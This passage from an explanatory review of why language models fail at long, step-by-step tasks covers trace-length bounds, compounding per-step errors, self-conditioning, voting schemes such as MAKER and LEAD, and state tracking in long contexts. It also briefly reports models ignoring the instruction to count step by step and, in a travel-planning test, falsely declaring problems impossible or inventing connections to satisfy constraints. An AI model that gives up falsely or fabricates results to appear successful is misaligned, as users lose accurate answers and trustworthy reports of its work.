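They tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and an early version of QwQ. For DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the number of tokens in successful attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of cells. No model solved a grid with more than 100 cells. The length of o3-mini's output peaked at around that size and then fell, but the other models showed no such peak. Reasoning models therefore do not all write less when a problem is too large for them.

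Even with o3-mini, it is hard to tell whether the model failed because it wrote too little or wrote less because it was getting nowhere. It solved nothing above 100 cells, so every attempt on the falling part of the curve was a failure. OpenAI provides an effort setting to control how much its models reason. At high effort, o3-mini used more tokens on every size of grid and solved larger grids, up to ten by ten. Stopping early was therefore part of the problem, but more effort did not get the model past 100 cells.

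Ding and colleagues made a similar comparison on LongReasonArena, their collection of programming exercises that models work through by hand. They changed how much GPT-5 reasoned, and separately changed how much text the smaller model Qwen3-8B could hold:

| Change | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, from medium to high effort | +2.4 points | +1.5 points | +5.8 points |
| Qwen3-8B, from a 32K to a 128K context window | −0.3 points | −0.2 points | +0.3 points |

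Giving Qwen3-8B four times as much space made no measurable difference to its scores. When the researchers repeated its test with eight random seeds, the scores ranged from 47.8% to 50.6% on Level 1 and from 14.4% to 16.3% on Level 2, so changes of a few tenths of a point are noise. Ding and colleagues conclude that the main constraint is the model's reasoning rather than its context window. That seems right for this model, but they extended the window with YaRN, a technique for stretching a model's range after training. A model that learned to reason within a shorter window may not make good use of the extra room.

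GPT-5's 5.8-point gain at Level 3 is probably real. If its scores vary from run to run about as much as Qwen3-8B's, that gain is much larger than the noise, while the smaller gains on the other two levels are less certain. Reasoning for longer raised its Level 3 accuracy by about a fifth, but GPT-5 still got two thirds of the Level 3 problems wrong.

### The least text a problem needs

Some problems require a minimum amount of written reasoning, however good the model is. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that, in an idealised transformer, the written reasoning must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input for three problems. These are comparing the number of ones and zeros, deciding whether a list contains two numbers that add up with its last number to a multiple of a given number, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

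Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, prove similar results for a different idealised transformer, in which each attention head (a part that fetches information from earlier in the text) can read only one position at a time. One task they consider is parity, which means finding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even or odd number of 1s. They show that if the trace is much shorter than the string, one can fix some of the digits so that the heads only pick up information from those. The trace and the answer are then the same whatever the remaining digits are. But changing any one of the remaining digits changes the correct answer, so the model must be wrong on either the original string or the changed one. To avoid such errors, the trace has to grow in proportion to the length of the string.

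The same argument gives a minimum trace length for finding a median, multiplying and finding paths. Multiplying two *N*-digit binary numbers requires a trace that grows at least in proportion to *N*. A trace proportional to *N* log *N* is enough, and is much shorter than the *N*² steps of long multiplication.

These minimum trace lengths depend on how the transformer is idealised. According to Amiri and colleagues, parity needs a long trace, but in Tomlinson and colleagues' idealisation it needs none, because the transformer can carry a small summary of what it has read so far, and one digit is enough for parity. Real transformers have great difficulty learning parity on long strings without a trace, so Amiri and colleagues' stricter idealisation is closer to practice on this problem. Both sets of proofs also concern the worst case, so a model could get most inputs right with a shorter trace.

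*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) considers average accuracy instead. It proves that on some tasks, the accuracy of any transformer that writes only a fixed number of tokens approaches that of guessing as the input grows, regardless of its training. In one such task, the model gets a list of ways to rearrange five objects and has to find their combined effect, which has 60 possible values. The researchers trained small transformers on lists of 8 to 128 items. Those that wrote down the running result after every item were always right, but when the researchers erased these results before the answer, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60. Models trained to write fewer steps than there were items could not solve the task.

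However, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer can imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine by writing *t* tokens. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce what a transformer does with *t* tokens and an input of length *n* in roughly *t*² + *n*² steps. If the trace can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. A trace that grows only with the logarithm of the input length adds little, and would not be enough to find paths in a network unless a widely held conjecture is false.

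We can't conclude much from this about whether a particular model will get a particular problem right. Like other proofs that transformers can simulate Turing machines, Merrill and Sabharwal's shows only that suitable networks exist, and it assumes an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified design. A trained network may not carry out the steps reliably. A polynomial number of steps can also be far too many in practice. A method that takes *n*² steps needs a million for an input of 1,000 items, which is several times more than current models can write.

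The minimum trace lengths are usually too small to explain the failures. For parity, the trace needs to grow in proportion to the string, but the proportion can be low. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 digits and found that the models could leave out about two of every three intermediate results and still succeed. Laber and colleagues gave reasoning models 75,000 tokens for 500-digit strings, or 150 tokens per digit. For Tower of Hanoi, the list of moves sets a minimum, which was only 4% of the token limit at the size where the models Apple tested were failing.

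A tight enough limit on reasoning length does cause failures. Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to reason in its answer, using exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On number matching and path finding, accuracy fell as inputs grew under the shorter limits, but 200 words were enough for nearly perfect accuracy at an input size of 101. When comparing the number of ones and zeros, the model often refused to count step by step as instructed, or jumped to a wrong total. With internal reasoning on, it was nearly always right on the same problem, so it clearly failed because it skipped steps it could probably have done.

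A model can also write at length and still get the answer wrong. On strings of 101 digits, Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens, or roughly 80 to 90 per digit, to decide whether there were more ones than zeros. It was right only about three quarters of the time, while guessing would have been right half the time.

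## Iteration: how errors build up over repeated steps

A model with plenty of room to write can still fail because it gets one step wrong. On a long task, even a small risk at each step makes a mistake somewhere likely. Sinha and colleagues put this into a formula. If a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, its step accuracy, then the chance of t steps without a mistake is p multiplied by itself t times:

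```
P(no mistake in t steps) = p^t
```

The horizon length H is the number of steps at which this chance falls to a chosen level s. Setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so:

```
H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

| Step accuracy | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon for a 50% chance of success | 7 | 69 | 693 | 6,931 |
| Horizon for an 80% chance of success | 2 | 22 | 223 | 2,231 |

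When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors has a horizon ten times as long. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step has this effect, though it would look like a tiny improvement on a test of single steps.

The formula p^t assumes that every step has the same accuracy, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects itself, so a single error makes the run fail. Accuracy falls faster than p^t if later steps are more error-prone, and more slowly if the model corrects some of its mistakes.

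A single value of p can also hide how the errors are spread across steps. A model that gets every step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps 37% of the time. A model that never fails on 99 of the steps and gets the last one right 37% of the time will have the same overall success rate, but the two models need different remedies.

### A steady error rate can look like a collapse

DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of Apple's eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles but none with nine disks. A steady error rate could explain this drop. A model that makes an error about once in 150 moves would solve 66% of six-disk puzzles, 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and 3% of nine-disk puzzles. There would then be a 43% chance that 25 attempts at the nine-disk puzzle all fail.

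This doesn't prove that the error rate was steady. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made an error earlier with twelve disks than with ten, which is evidence against a steady rate. Laber and colleagues' addition curves fit the formula better, and their largest model's curve corresponds to a step accuracy of about 99.7%.

Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, looked for the same exponential shape on much harder problems. Project Euler is a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require some programming. Holmes and Schmitt measured the size of each of 50 puzzles by the geometric mean of the five fastest recorded human times. They modelled a system's chance of success as p^t, where t is this human time.

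For each of 22 configurations (a model at a given effort setting, sometimes with extra software around it), they sorted the problems into six groups by human time and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the success rate. The line had to pass through 100% at zero time. The median R² was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit. The half-life, the human time at which the fitted success rate falls to 50%, ranged from 0.12 hours (about seven minutes) for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 4.07 hours for GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting.

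These fits are weaker evidence than they look. Each one rests on at most six points. Holmes and Schmitt dropped any group in which a model solved nothing, because zero has no logarithm, but those are the groups that would reveal a sudden collapse. R² was only 0.47 for GPT-5.1 and 0.65 for GPT-5, and they have no clear explanation. GPT-5.4's estimated half-life also rose from 3.8 to 5.0 hours when they used eight groups instead of five.

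Project Euler problems are also poorly suited to studying how errors accumulate. Holmes and Schmitt note that a typical problem depends on finding one mathematical idea, after which there is little left to get wrong. The exponential shape might therefore reflect how hard the ideas are to find. Testing whether errors accumulate requires a task in which every step is known and can be checked.

### A running total over many turns

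Sinha and colleagues' dictionary task meets this requirement. The model looks up the words it is given and adds their values to a running total. In the main experiment, the dictionary contained 100 words with values between −99 and 99. The model received one word per turn and had to reply with the new total without writing any reasoning.

The researchers ran seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, 100 times each. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below a 50% chance of an error-free run within 15 turns. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, that drop would have taken 69 turns. A drop within 15 turns corresponds to a constant accuracy of only about 95%.

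Larger models lasted longer, even though there was little room for improvement on the first step. The formula predicts this, since small differences in step accuracy become large differences in horizon length. The formula also assumes that step accuracy stays constant, but it fell as the turns went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn separately and counted it as correct if the model added the right value to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong.

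Models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up words or only had to add two numbers. When they were given the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined much faster when they also had to look up each number in the text, so most of the difficulty came from combining lookup with updating the total.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

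Step accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer. It might also fall because the conversation fills up with the model's own mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Length and mistakes increase together in an ordinary run, so the researchers separated them by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. They kept the conversation the same length in every version and measured accuracy at turn 100.

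Both explanations were partly right. When the history was completely correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which must be due to length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history increased, and length cannot explain that.

Larger models stayed accurate over long histories, but mistakes in the history still led them to make more. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but became less accurate as the researchers added mistakes to it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because training rewards a model for predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, including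 unwanted ones.

Gemma3-12B also lasted longer when the researchers let it refer only to its most recent turns, and the fewer turns they kept, the better it did. The model can do without the older turns because the latest total contains everything it needs from them. This test alone can't separate the two causes, because a shorter history has both less text and fewer mistakes.

Telling the models to verify the previous total at each turn, and to add up the whole history again if necessary, was less successful. Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning became more accurate in the early turns, but the checks used up the context window and performance then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

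Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in published records of failed attempts by AI agents, which are models that take many actions in pursuit of a goal. They judged that a similar pattern occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shopping site), and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). These estimates are much weaker evidence than the edited histories. They come from reading annotations by hand, and an agent may instead repeat a mistake because its original plan was bad.

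### What thinking changes

With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models no longer showed self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether the earlier answers were all correct or all wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so it may weaken the model's tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The software also removes the reasoning traces from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn more independently. The traces the researchers read did not refer back to earlier answers.

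Writing out the reasoning is probably not enough by itself to stop errors from building up. Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step still became less accurate when the history contained more errors. This comparison is imperfect, however, because the researchers had to fill the history with generated reasoning that contained mistakes of its own. Without earlier reasoning in the conversation, the models stopped reasoning.

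The result for thinking models concerns mistakes in earlier turns. The experiment did not vary mistakes within a single long trace, which remain in view as the model continues. Thinking models may therefore ignore a wrong answer from an earlier turn but still build on a mistake earlier in the same trace.

Sinha and colleagues did measure how many steps a model can complete in a single turn. They gave it many words at once and searched for the longest list that it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without any written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get beyond six words. Thinking models managed far more. If one assumes a constant error rate, the 80% lengths can be converted into error rates and 50% horizons:

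| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Steps per error | Horizon at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 9,800 | about 6,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | about 1,900 | about 1,300 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1,700 | about 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 540 | about 370 |

The figures in the last two columns are rough because the researchers ran only 20 to 50 trials per test for these models. A thinking model can also correct itself before it answers, so its raw error rate may be higher than these figures. Addition also makes the test easier, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in separate groups. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrices (small grids of numbers), whose products are harder to compute in parallel. Without written reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices. Thinking again helped substantially.

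These models all date from 2025, and current ones can probably go further. The differences between the 2025 models fit the formula well. GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which requires a step accuracy of 99.99% instead of 99.8% if each model's error rate is constant.

### One step per call

If a model fails because the text it has already written interferes with later steps, it should do better when it can't see that text. A program can send the model a separate request, or call, for each step, containing only the instructions and the current state. The program then puts the model's new state into the next call.

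Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, compared three ways of having models solve Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping puzzles, using a supplied strategy that required no search. The model either wrote the whole solution in one response, did as many steps as it could before starting a new response from the state it had reached, or did one step per call. One step per call was generally the most reliable, even though restarting also keeps the text fairly short. But GPT-5.2 did better with restarting on the larger Checker Jumping puzzles.

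Isolation is not enough for a long task, though, because the chance of getting all t steps right is still p^t when each step is a separate call. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) combined isolation with voting. Their system, MAKER, solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Each call contained the rules, the previous move, the position of every disk and a short procedure. The model was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved that disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. The model replied with a move and the resulting position. Having a simple rule for every move probably helps explain why the system succeeded, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed on Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' staged version of the puzzle.

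Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model. In their preliminary tests, it got 0.22% of moves wrong, which gives it a 50% horizon of about 315 moves. Its chance of completing the full puzzle without correction would have been about one in 10^1003.

### How voting corrects random errors

To correct errors, MAKER asked for the same move several times and stopped when one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose the model gives the correct answer with probability p and a single wrong answer otherwise. Every sequence of votes that puts the correct answer k ahead has a mirror image that puts the wrong answer k ahead. The mirror image has k more wrong votes and k fewer correct ones, so it is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p) / p)^k. The chance that the correct answer wins is therefore:

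```
P(correct answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 - p) / p)^k)
```

With an error rate of 0.22%, a small increase in the required lead changes the outcome of the whole run:

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 0.22% | Effectively zero |
| 2 votes | About 5 in a million | 0.6% |
| 3 votes | About 1 in 100 million | 99% |

MAKER required a lead of three. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so total cost grows only slightly faster than the number of moves. Meyerson and colleagues projected a cost of about $3,500 for a 95% chance of success. The reasoning model o3-mini made slightly fewer errors but would have cost an estimated $9,400.

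Voting is practical only because the steps are small. To vote on a long answer, the model has to produce the same correct answer several times, and each extra step makes that less likely. Under the paper's formula, making 1,000 moves per call would multiply the cost by about six, and making 10,000 would multiply it by more than two billion.

The system also discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, instead of trying to repair it. Long responses were often a sign of confusion. The model was wrong in roughly one in a thousand responses up to about 700 tokens long, but in about one in ten longer ones. Discarding these responses had little effect on the average error rate, because they were rare. The more important effect was to reduce the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, since voting is most likely to fail on those moves.

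Sinha and colleagues had much less success with voting. In each turn, they took a vote among Gemma3-12B's answers for the running total, using as many tokens as a written chain of thought would have. This improved its performance only slightly. A likely reason is that all the votes were based on the same conversation, including its earlier mistakes. Voting removes errors that vary between attempts, but self-conditioning may bias every attempt in the same way.

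### What the million moves establish

MAKER's result is strong evidence that a model can fail on a long puzzle even when it can do every step. The error rate per move also stayed about the same as Meyerson and colleagues added disks. Larger puzzles therefore did not make each move harder for the models they tested, at least when every move had its own call. Claude's earlier mistakes on the twelve-disk puzzle had raised the possibility that they would.

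The experiment doesn't show which part of the long trace causes the errors. A fresh call removes the earlier text and any mistakes in it, and gives the model the exact current position. Any of these changes could explain the improvement. An ordinary program also took over the iteration by passing each position to the next call and counting the votes.

The model did no planning either. The researchers supplied the procedure and decided what counted as a step. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from Cognizant, where most of them work, describes MAKER's task as "flawless execution of a known plan".

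Meyerson and colleagues also tried a more general version, in which the model itself splits a problem into parts and votes on the split as well as on the answers. This version scored 100% on multiplying two five-digit numbers and about 95% on six-digit numbers. These results are promising, but the problems take far fewer steps than a task with a million moves, and there are well-known ways to split up multiplication.

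### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

Voting works only if the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a larger lead makes the correct answer less likely to win. It wins 40% of the time with a required lead of one vote, 23% with a lead of three, and under 2% with a lead of ten.

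MAKER came close to this problem once. On move 10,241, it needed 18 votes to reach a decision, so at least eight of them were wrong. At an average error rate of 0.22%, that would practically never happen by chance. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the wrong responses that Meyerson and colleagues published, the model read one peg's list from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it, when it should have moved disk 2. The correct move eventually won, but the researchers found no reason why this position was so much harder than others.

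In Checker Jumping, such steps are common enough to stop the method from working. Pushkin and Abbé sampled every step of the solution 50 times and found almost no errors on most steps, but o4-mini got a few steps wrong more than half the time once there were 12 or more checkers of each colour. GPT-5.2 did the same with 15. In Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move with up to 12 disks.

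Most errors in Checker Jumping were copying mistakes, in which the model chose a correct move but wrote out the new board incorrectly. On its hardest steps, o4-mini omitted one red checker from a long row of identical ones, while GPT-5.2 added an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers, like the disks in Tower of Hanoi, would help, but they did not test this. The hard steps also differed between models, so the difficulty may come more from how each model handles repeated symbols than from the puzzle itself.

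When every step has its own call, the model cannot recover from such an error, because the next call receives the wrong board as if it were correct. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck, and they designed their method, LEAD, to get around it.

LEAD first asks for the next step several times, and accepts the answer if every response agrees. If they disagree, it asks the model to write out eight steps at a time, starting both from the current board and from the previous one. Responses that start from the previous board must first reproduce the step already taken, or LEAD discards them. It then compares what the remaining responses give for the step in question, and continues until one answer has a lead of three. These were the success rates on Checker Jumping, by the number of checkers of each colour:

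| | o4-mini, 11 | o4-mini, 12 | o4-mini, 13 | GPT-5.2, 14 | GPT-5.2, 15 | GPT-5.2, 16 | GPT-5.2, 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step per call | 14% | 0% | 0% | 36% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| With voting | 76% | 16% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

With ordinary voting, GPT-5.2 failed every puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour but solved 96% of those with 16, which take 33 more moves. A single bad step can explain this if it occurs only in the smaller puzzle, but neither the number of steps nor a constant error rate can.

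LEAD works partly because a step can be hard at the start of a response but easier later. GPT-5.2 got the hardest step of the 15-checker puzzle right half the time when it began a response there, 74% of the time when it began one step earlier, and every time when it began two steps earlier. Even one or two correct steps earlier in the response seem to help the model, much as earlier errors harm it. This would also explain why GPT-5.2 did better with restarts than with one step per call, since a restart usually puts a hard step partway through a response.

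Dividing a task too finely can therefore create errors as well as prevent them. With o4-mini, LEAD's longer responses were slightly less accurate than single steps on the easy moves but more accurate on the hardest ones. LEAD did not always beat ordinary voting. With 14 checkers of each colour, Qwen3-235B solved every puzzle with voting but only 84% with LEAD.

LEAD can also miss an error if all the first responses give the same wrong answer. This happened so often with GPT-5.2 on 17 checkers that the researchers raised the number of first responses from 17 to 70 per step to make disagreement more likely. GPT-5.2 then solved 80% of these puzzles, but used an average of 43.5 million tokens for a solution of 323 moves.

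## Keeping track: finding and updating facts in a long trace

MAKER and LEAD gave the model the current board in every call. A model that writes one continuous trace has to find the latest board, total or list of free chairs itself, among all the earlier versions still in the text.

### How a model picks out the latest value

A transformer retrieves earlier facts through attention. Each attention head computes a query for the next token, a set of numbers that works like a search request. The head scores each earlier token by comparing the query with a key computed from that token. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 100% and uses them to average the information stored at those positions. Outdated entries that resemble the current value also receive weight, which leaves less for the current value.

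Suppose that the latest value scores g points higher than n outdated values, which all have the same score. Its share of the weight is then:

```
weight of latest value = e^g / (e^g + n)
```

If the latest value's attention score is 5 points higher than each outdated value's, it gets 94% of the weight among 10 outdated values, 60% among 100 and 13% among 1,000. Real models combine many attention heads and layers, so they can do better. But a lead that is large enough in a short trace may become too small as outdated values accumulate.

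This invented trace shows the kind of mistake that can result:

> The store starts with 40 boxes. 12 go out, which leaves 28. 15 come in, which makes 43. 20 go out, which leaves 23. 9 come in, which makes 52.

The last total should be 32. The model added 9 to 43, which was the correct total before 20 boxes went out. Its addition is right, but it used an old value, so every later total will be 20 too high.

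*Unable to Forget* (2025) describes a test of how well models keep track of changing facts. The model reads a stream of updates to as many as 46 items, such as a new value for "tools" or "landform", and then must report the last value of each. An item can have up to 400 values. The last one is easy to locate in principle, but hard to tell apart from the earlier ones.

Old and new values can each disrupt recall of the other. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compares the two effects in 39 models. In every model, old values disrupted recall of new ones more than the reverse, whereas people usually show the opposite pattern in similar memory tests. This is a problem for long traces, which nearly always need the newest value. When old values interfered, the models tended to return an early value and rarely invented one. More than 97% of the wrong answers came with no sign of uncertainty,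 so a reader would have trouble spotting them.

### Two Sum: right arithmetic, wrong lookup

Tests like these supply the values in the prompt. Ding and colleagues looked at what happens during reasoning, using the programming exercise Two Sum, the lookup problem on which QwQ's accuracy fell with the logarithm of the list's length. The model receives a list of numbers and a target, and has to give the positions of the two numbers that add up to the target. The standard method, which requires only subtraction and lookup, goes through the list one number at a time, subtracts each from the target, and checks whether the result appeared earlier in the list.

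Ding and colleagues report an R² of 0.975 for QwQ's decline. The model failed completely once lists reached 1,000 numbers. In its traces, 98% of the equations were correct, so arithmetic was not the main problem.

One of the two kinds of lookup error in the traces is losing track of positions in the list. For example, one list had −5377, −22651 and 27401 at positions 74, 75 and 76. QwQ got position 74 right, then skipped −22651 and wrote 27401 at position 75. After a slip like this, a model may still find the right pair of numbers, but it will report the wrong positions. Most errors on short lists were of this kind.

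On longer lists, QwQ more often missed the pair altogether. In one case the target was 1973, and the correct pair was 31753 at position 156 and −29780 at position 382. When QwQ reached position 382, it correctly worked out that it needed 31753, but wrote that this number was not present, even though it had written the number itself at position 156. By then the trace probably contained hundreds of lines that correctly ended in "not present", and the model may have continued the pattern. Ding and colleagues did not test this explanation.

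Missing a pair at position 200 has no effect on the check at position 382, so only one lookup has to succeed, and missed pairs don't compound as the formula p^t describes. This may partly explain why accuracy fell with the logarithm of the length instead of exponentially. Skipped numbers do add up, because a skip anywhere before the answer shifts the positions that the model outputs.

QwQ's output limit may also have contributed to the complete failure at 1,000 numbers. QwQ could write at most 32,000 tokens, and each line of its working takes roughly 20. One pass through 1,000 numbers would use about 20,000 tokens and leave too little room for a second. The limit may have kept QwQ from finding and correcting the lookup errors in the traces, but it can't explain why they occurred.

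Models do much better on tests that hide a fact in a long document and ask for it. Those tests usually require one lookup, in a text that doesn't change, and the question describes what to look for. In Two Sum, the model has to compute what to look for and repeat the lookup for every number while its own text keeps growing. For nearly every number there is no match, which the model can only know by checking everything that came before. Sinha and colleagues found a similar gap in their dictionary task between lookup alone and lookup combined with a running total.

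Lookup errors are common on other problems too. Ding and colleagues had GPT-5 read the traces in which QwQ reached a wrong answer on their benchmark, and it found retrieval failures in 71.1% of them. The broad definition covered forgotten conclusions as well as misread inputs. The figure doesn't measure how often these failures caused the wrong answer, and Ding and colleagues give no comparable figure for traces that ended correctly.

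### Length without a search

A long text might also make a model worse at using a fact it can find. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put all the information needed for a problem at the start of a prompt and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the information and the question, and accepted only a perfect copy.

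At 30,000 tokens, with essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as without the filler, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%. In an easier task, the model saw the values of 50 variables and had to add up three of them. By about 7,000 tokens, its accuracy had fallen 59 points from 96%, while its recital score had dropped by only 8 points.

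However, reciting a list in order is easier than picking three entries from it. A model that can copy all 50 values may still pick the wrong three to add. The recital test shows that the model could access the values, but it doesn't prove that the model looked them up correctly while solving the problem.

Du and colleagues then removed the distraction. They first replaced the essays with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. Finally, they blocked the model from attending to the filler at all. The model then had access to exactly the same text as in the short version, but with a large gap in the position numbers between the information and the question:

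| | No gap | 7,500 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, adding three variables | 97% | 62% | 47% |
| Llama, school mathematics | 86.1% | 82.8% | 66.5% |
| Mistral-7B, adding three variables | 66% | 55% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, school mathematics | 64.5% | 59.7% | 49.4% |

Similar text can't explain this drop, because the model saw no other text. Du and colleagues link it to earlier findings that training leaves models biased towards certain positions. Distance doesn't fully explain the drop either, because accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral when they put the blank spaces first and the information directly before the question.

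One of their examples shows how odd the resulting mistakes can be. The problem states that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 blank spaces, the model wrote in its trace that x2 equals 100, but a few lines later it wrote that it could not find x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

Larger models were much less affected. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the three variables perfectly with up to 30,000 blank spaces, and Gemini even improved on school mathematics. Claude's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 67.6 points, but its results should be read with caution. Its figures for variable sums are identical to those for coding at every length, which looks like a copying mistake in the table. The researchers did not test recital in these models, so it's unclear whether Claude could still retrieve the questions it got wrong.

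Shortening the text helps. Du and colleagues had Mistral recite the relevant information and then solve the problem in a new prompt that contained only the recital. When the original prompt included about 26,000 tokens of filler essays, this method raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. Accuracy also rose by 5.6 points without filler, so a small part of the improvement probably came from the recital itself.

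### More to track at once

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made problems more tedious without making them harder to understand. Their tasks include counting words, evaluating logical formulas, planning trips, and solving word problems about people who exchange apples. They generated 20 problems at each setting.

In the counting task, they varied both the length of the paragraph and the number of different words to count at the same time. They gave the models five attempts at each paragraph and accepted it if any attempt was right:

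| Words to count | Shortest paragraph | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 words | 100% | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 1 | 150 words | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 6 | 50 words | 100% | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| 6 | 150 words | 95% | 35% | 30% | 0% |

Lengthening the paragraph barely affected accuracy when the models counted one word, but it greatly reduced accuracy for every model except OpenAI's o1 when they counted six. With six words to count, the model must decide which of six totals to update as it reads each new word, so extra length does more harm. o1's accuracy dropped only at greater lengths, falling below 40% when it had to count three or more words in paragraphs of at least 2,000 words.

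The apple problems show a similar effect. Malek and colleagues added people irrelevant to the question, and the models kept track of them anyway. When the number of irrelevant people rose from one to six, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 58% to zero, and DeepSeek-R1's from 75% to 55%. Adding 60 irrelevant sentences while keeping one irrelevant person lowered GPT-4o's rate to 40% and DeepSeek-R1's to 50%. The extra people hurt GPT-4o more than the extra text did. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse with the extra text, but 20 problems per setting are too few to draw firm conclusions from the smaller differences.

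Malek and colleagues attribute the failures to several causes: small errors that accumulate over many steps, overlooked facts in long texts, poor state tracking, copying errors, unfamiliar wording, and the splitting of words into tokens. Models also took shortcuts. In the travel task, they often tried a few routes and declared the problem impossible, or invented connections that satisfied the constraints. The researchers identified these causes by reading examples and comparing scores, and did not count how often each occurred.

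Their explanation of copying errors does not fit all of their results. They report that models confuse parts of a logical formula more easily when the same few symbols keep recurring. But on the deepest formulas, five of the seven models scored higher with 8 possible symbols than with 16. Models may well make such mix-ups, but something else must make up for them, perhaps having fewer symbols to track.

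### Is there a ceiling at about 30 steps?

If losing track of state is a basic limitation of transformers, every model should fail after some number of steps, however it is trained. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* that the number of steps has such a limit. They tested 12 models on eight kinds of problem that require keeping track of an exact state, such as running a simple machine, following variables through a program, or navigating a website.

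The study's main task is to rearrange a list of 8, 12 or 16 items by swapping neighbours. A problem's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, and depths go up to 60. The model writes each swap and the resulting list. A program then applies the swaps to the starting list and accepts any sequence that produces the right order. The depth at which accuracy fell below 50% ranged from 19 for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for o3-mini. It was 27 for Claude Opus 4.5, the most recent model in the study.

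To measure how far a trace drifts from the truth, Guo and colleagues compare the set of lists the model wrote with the set its swaps would have produced. The score is the number of lists in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The average score fell from 0.83 at depth 5 to 0.45 at depth 20 and 0.04 at depth 50.

The score ignores the order of the lists, which can make it misleading for a single trace. Here it is worked out for one of their own examples of a failed trace:

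| Swap | List the model wrote | True list | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 1 4 2 5 | 3 1 4 2 5 | 1.00 |
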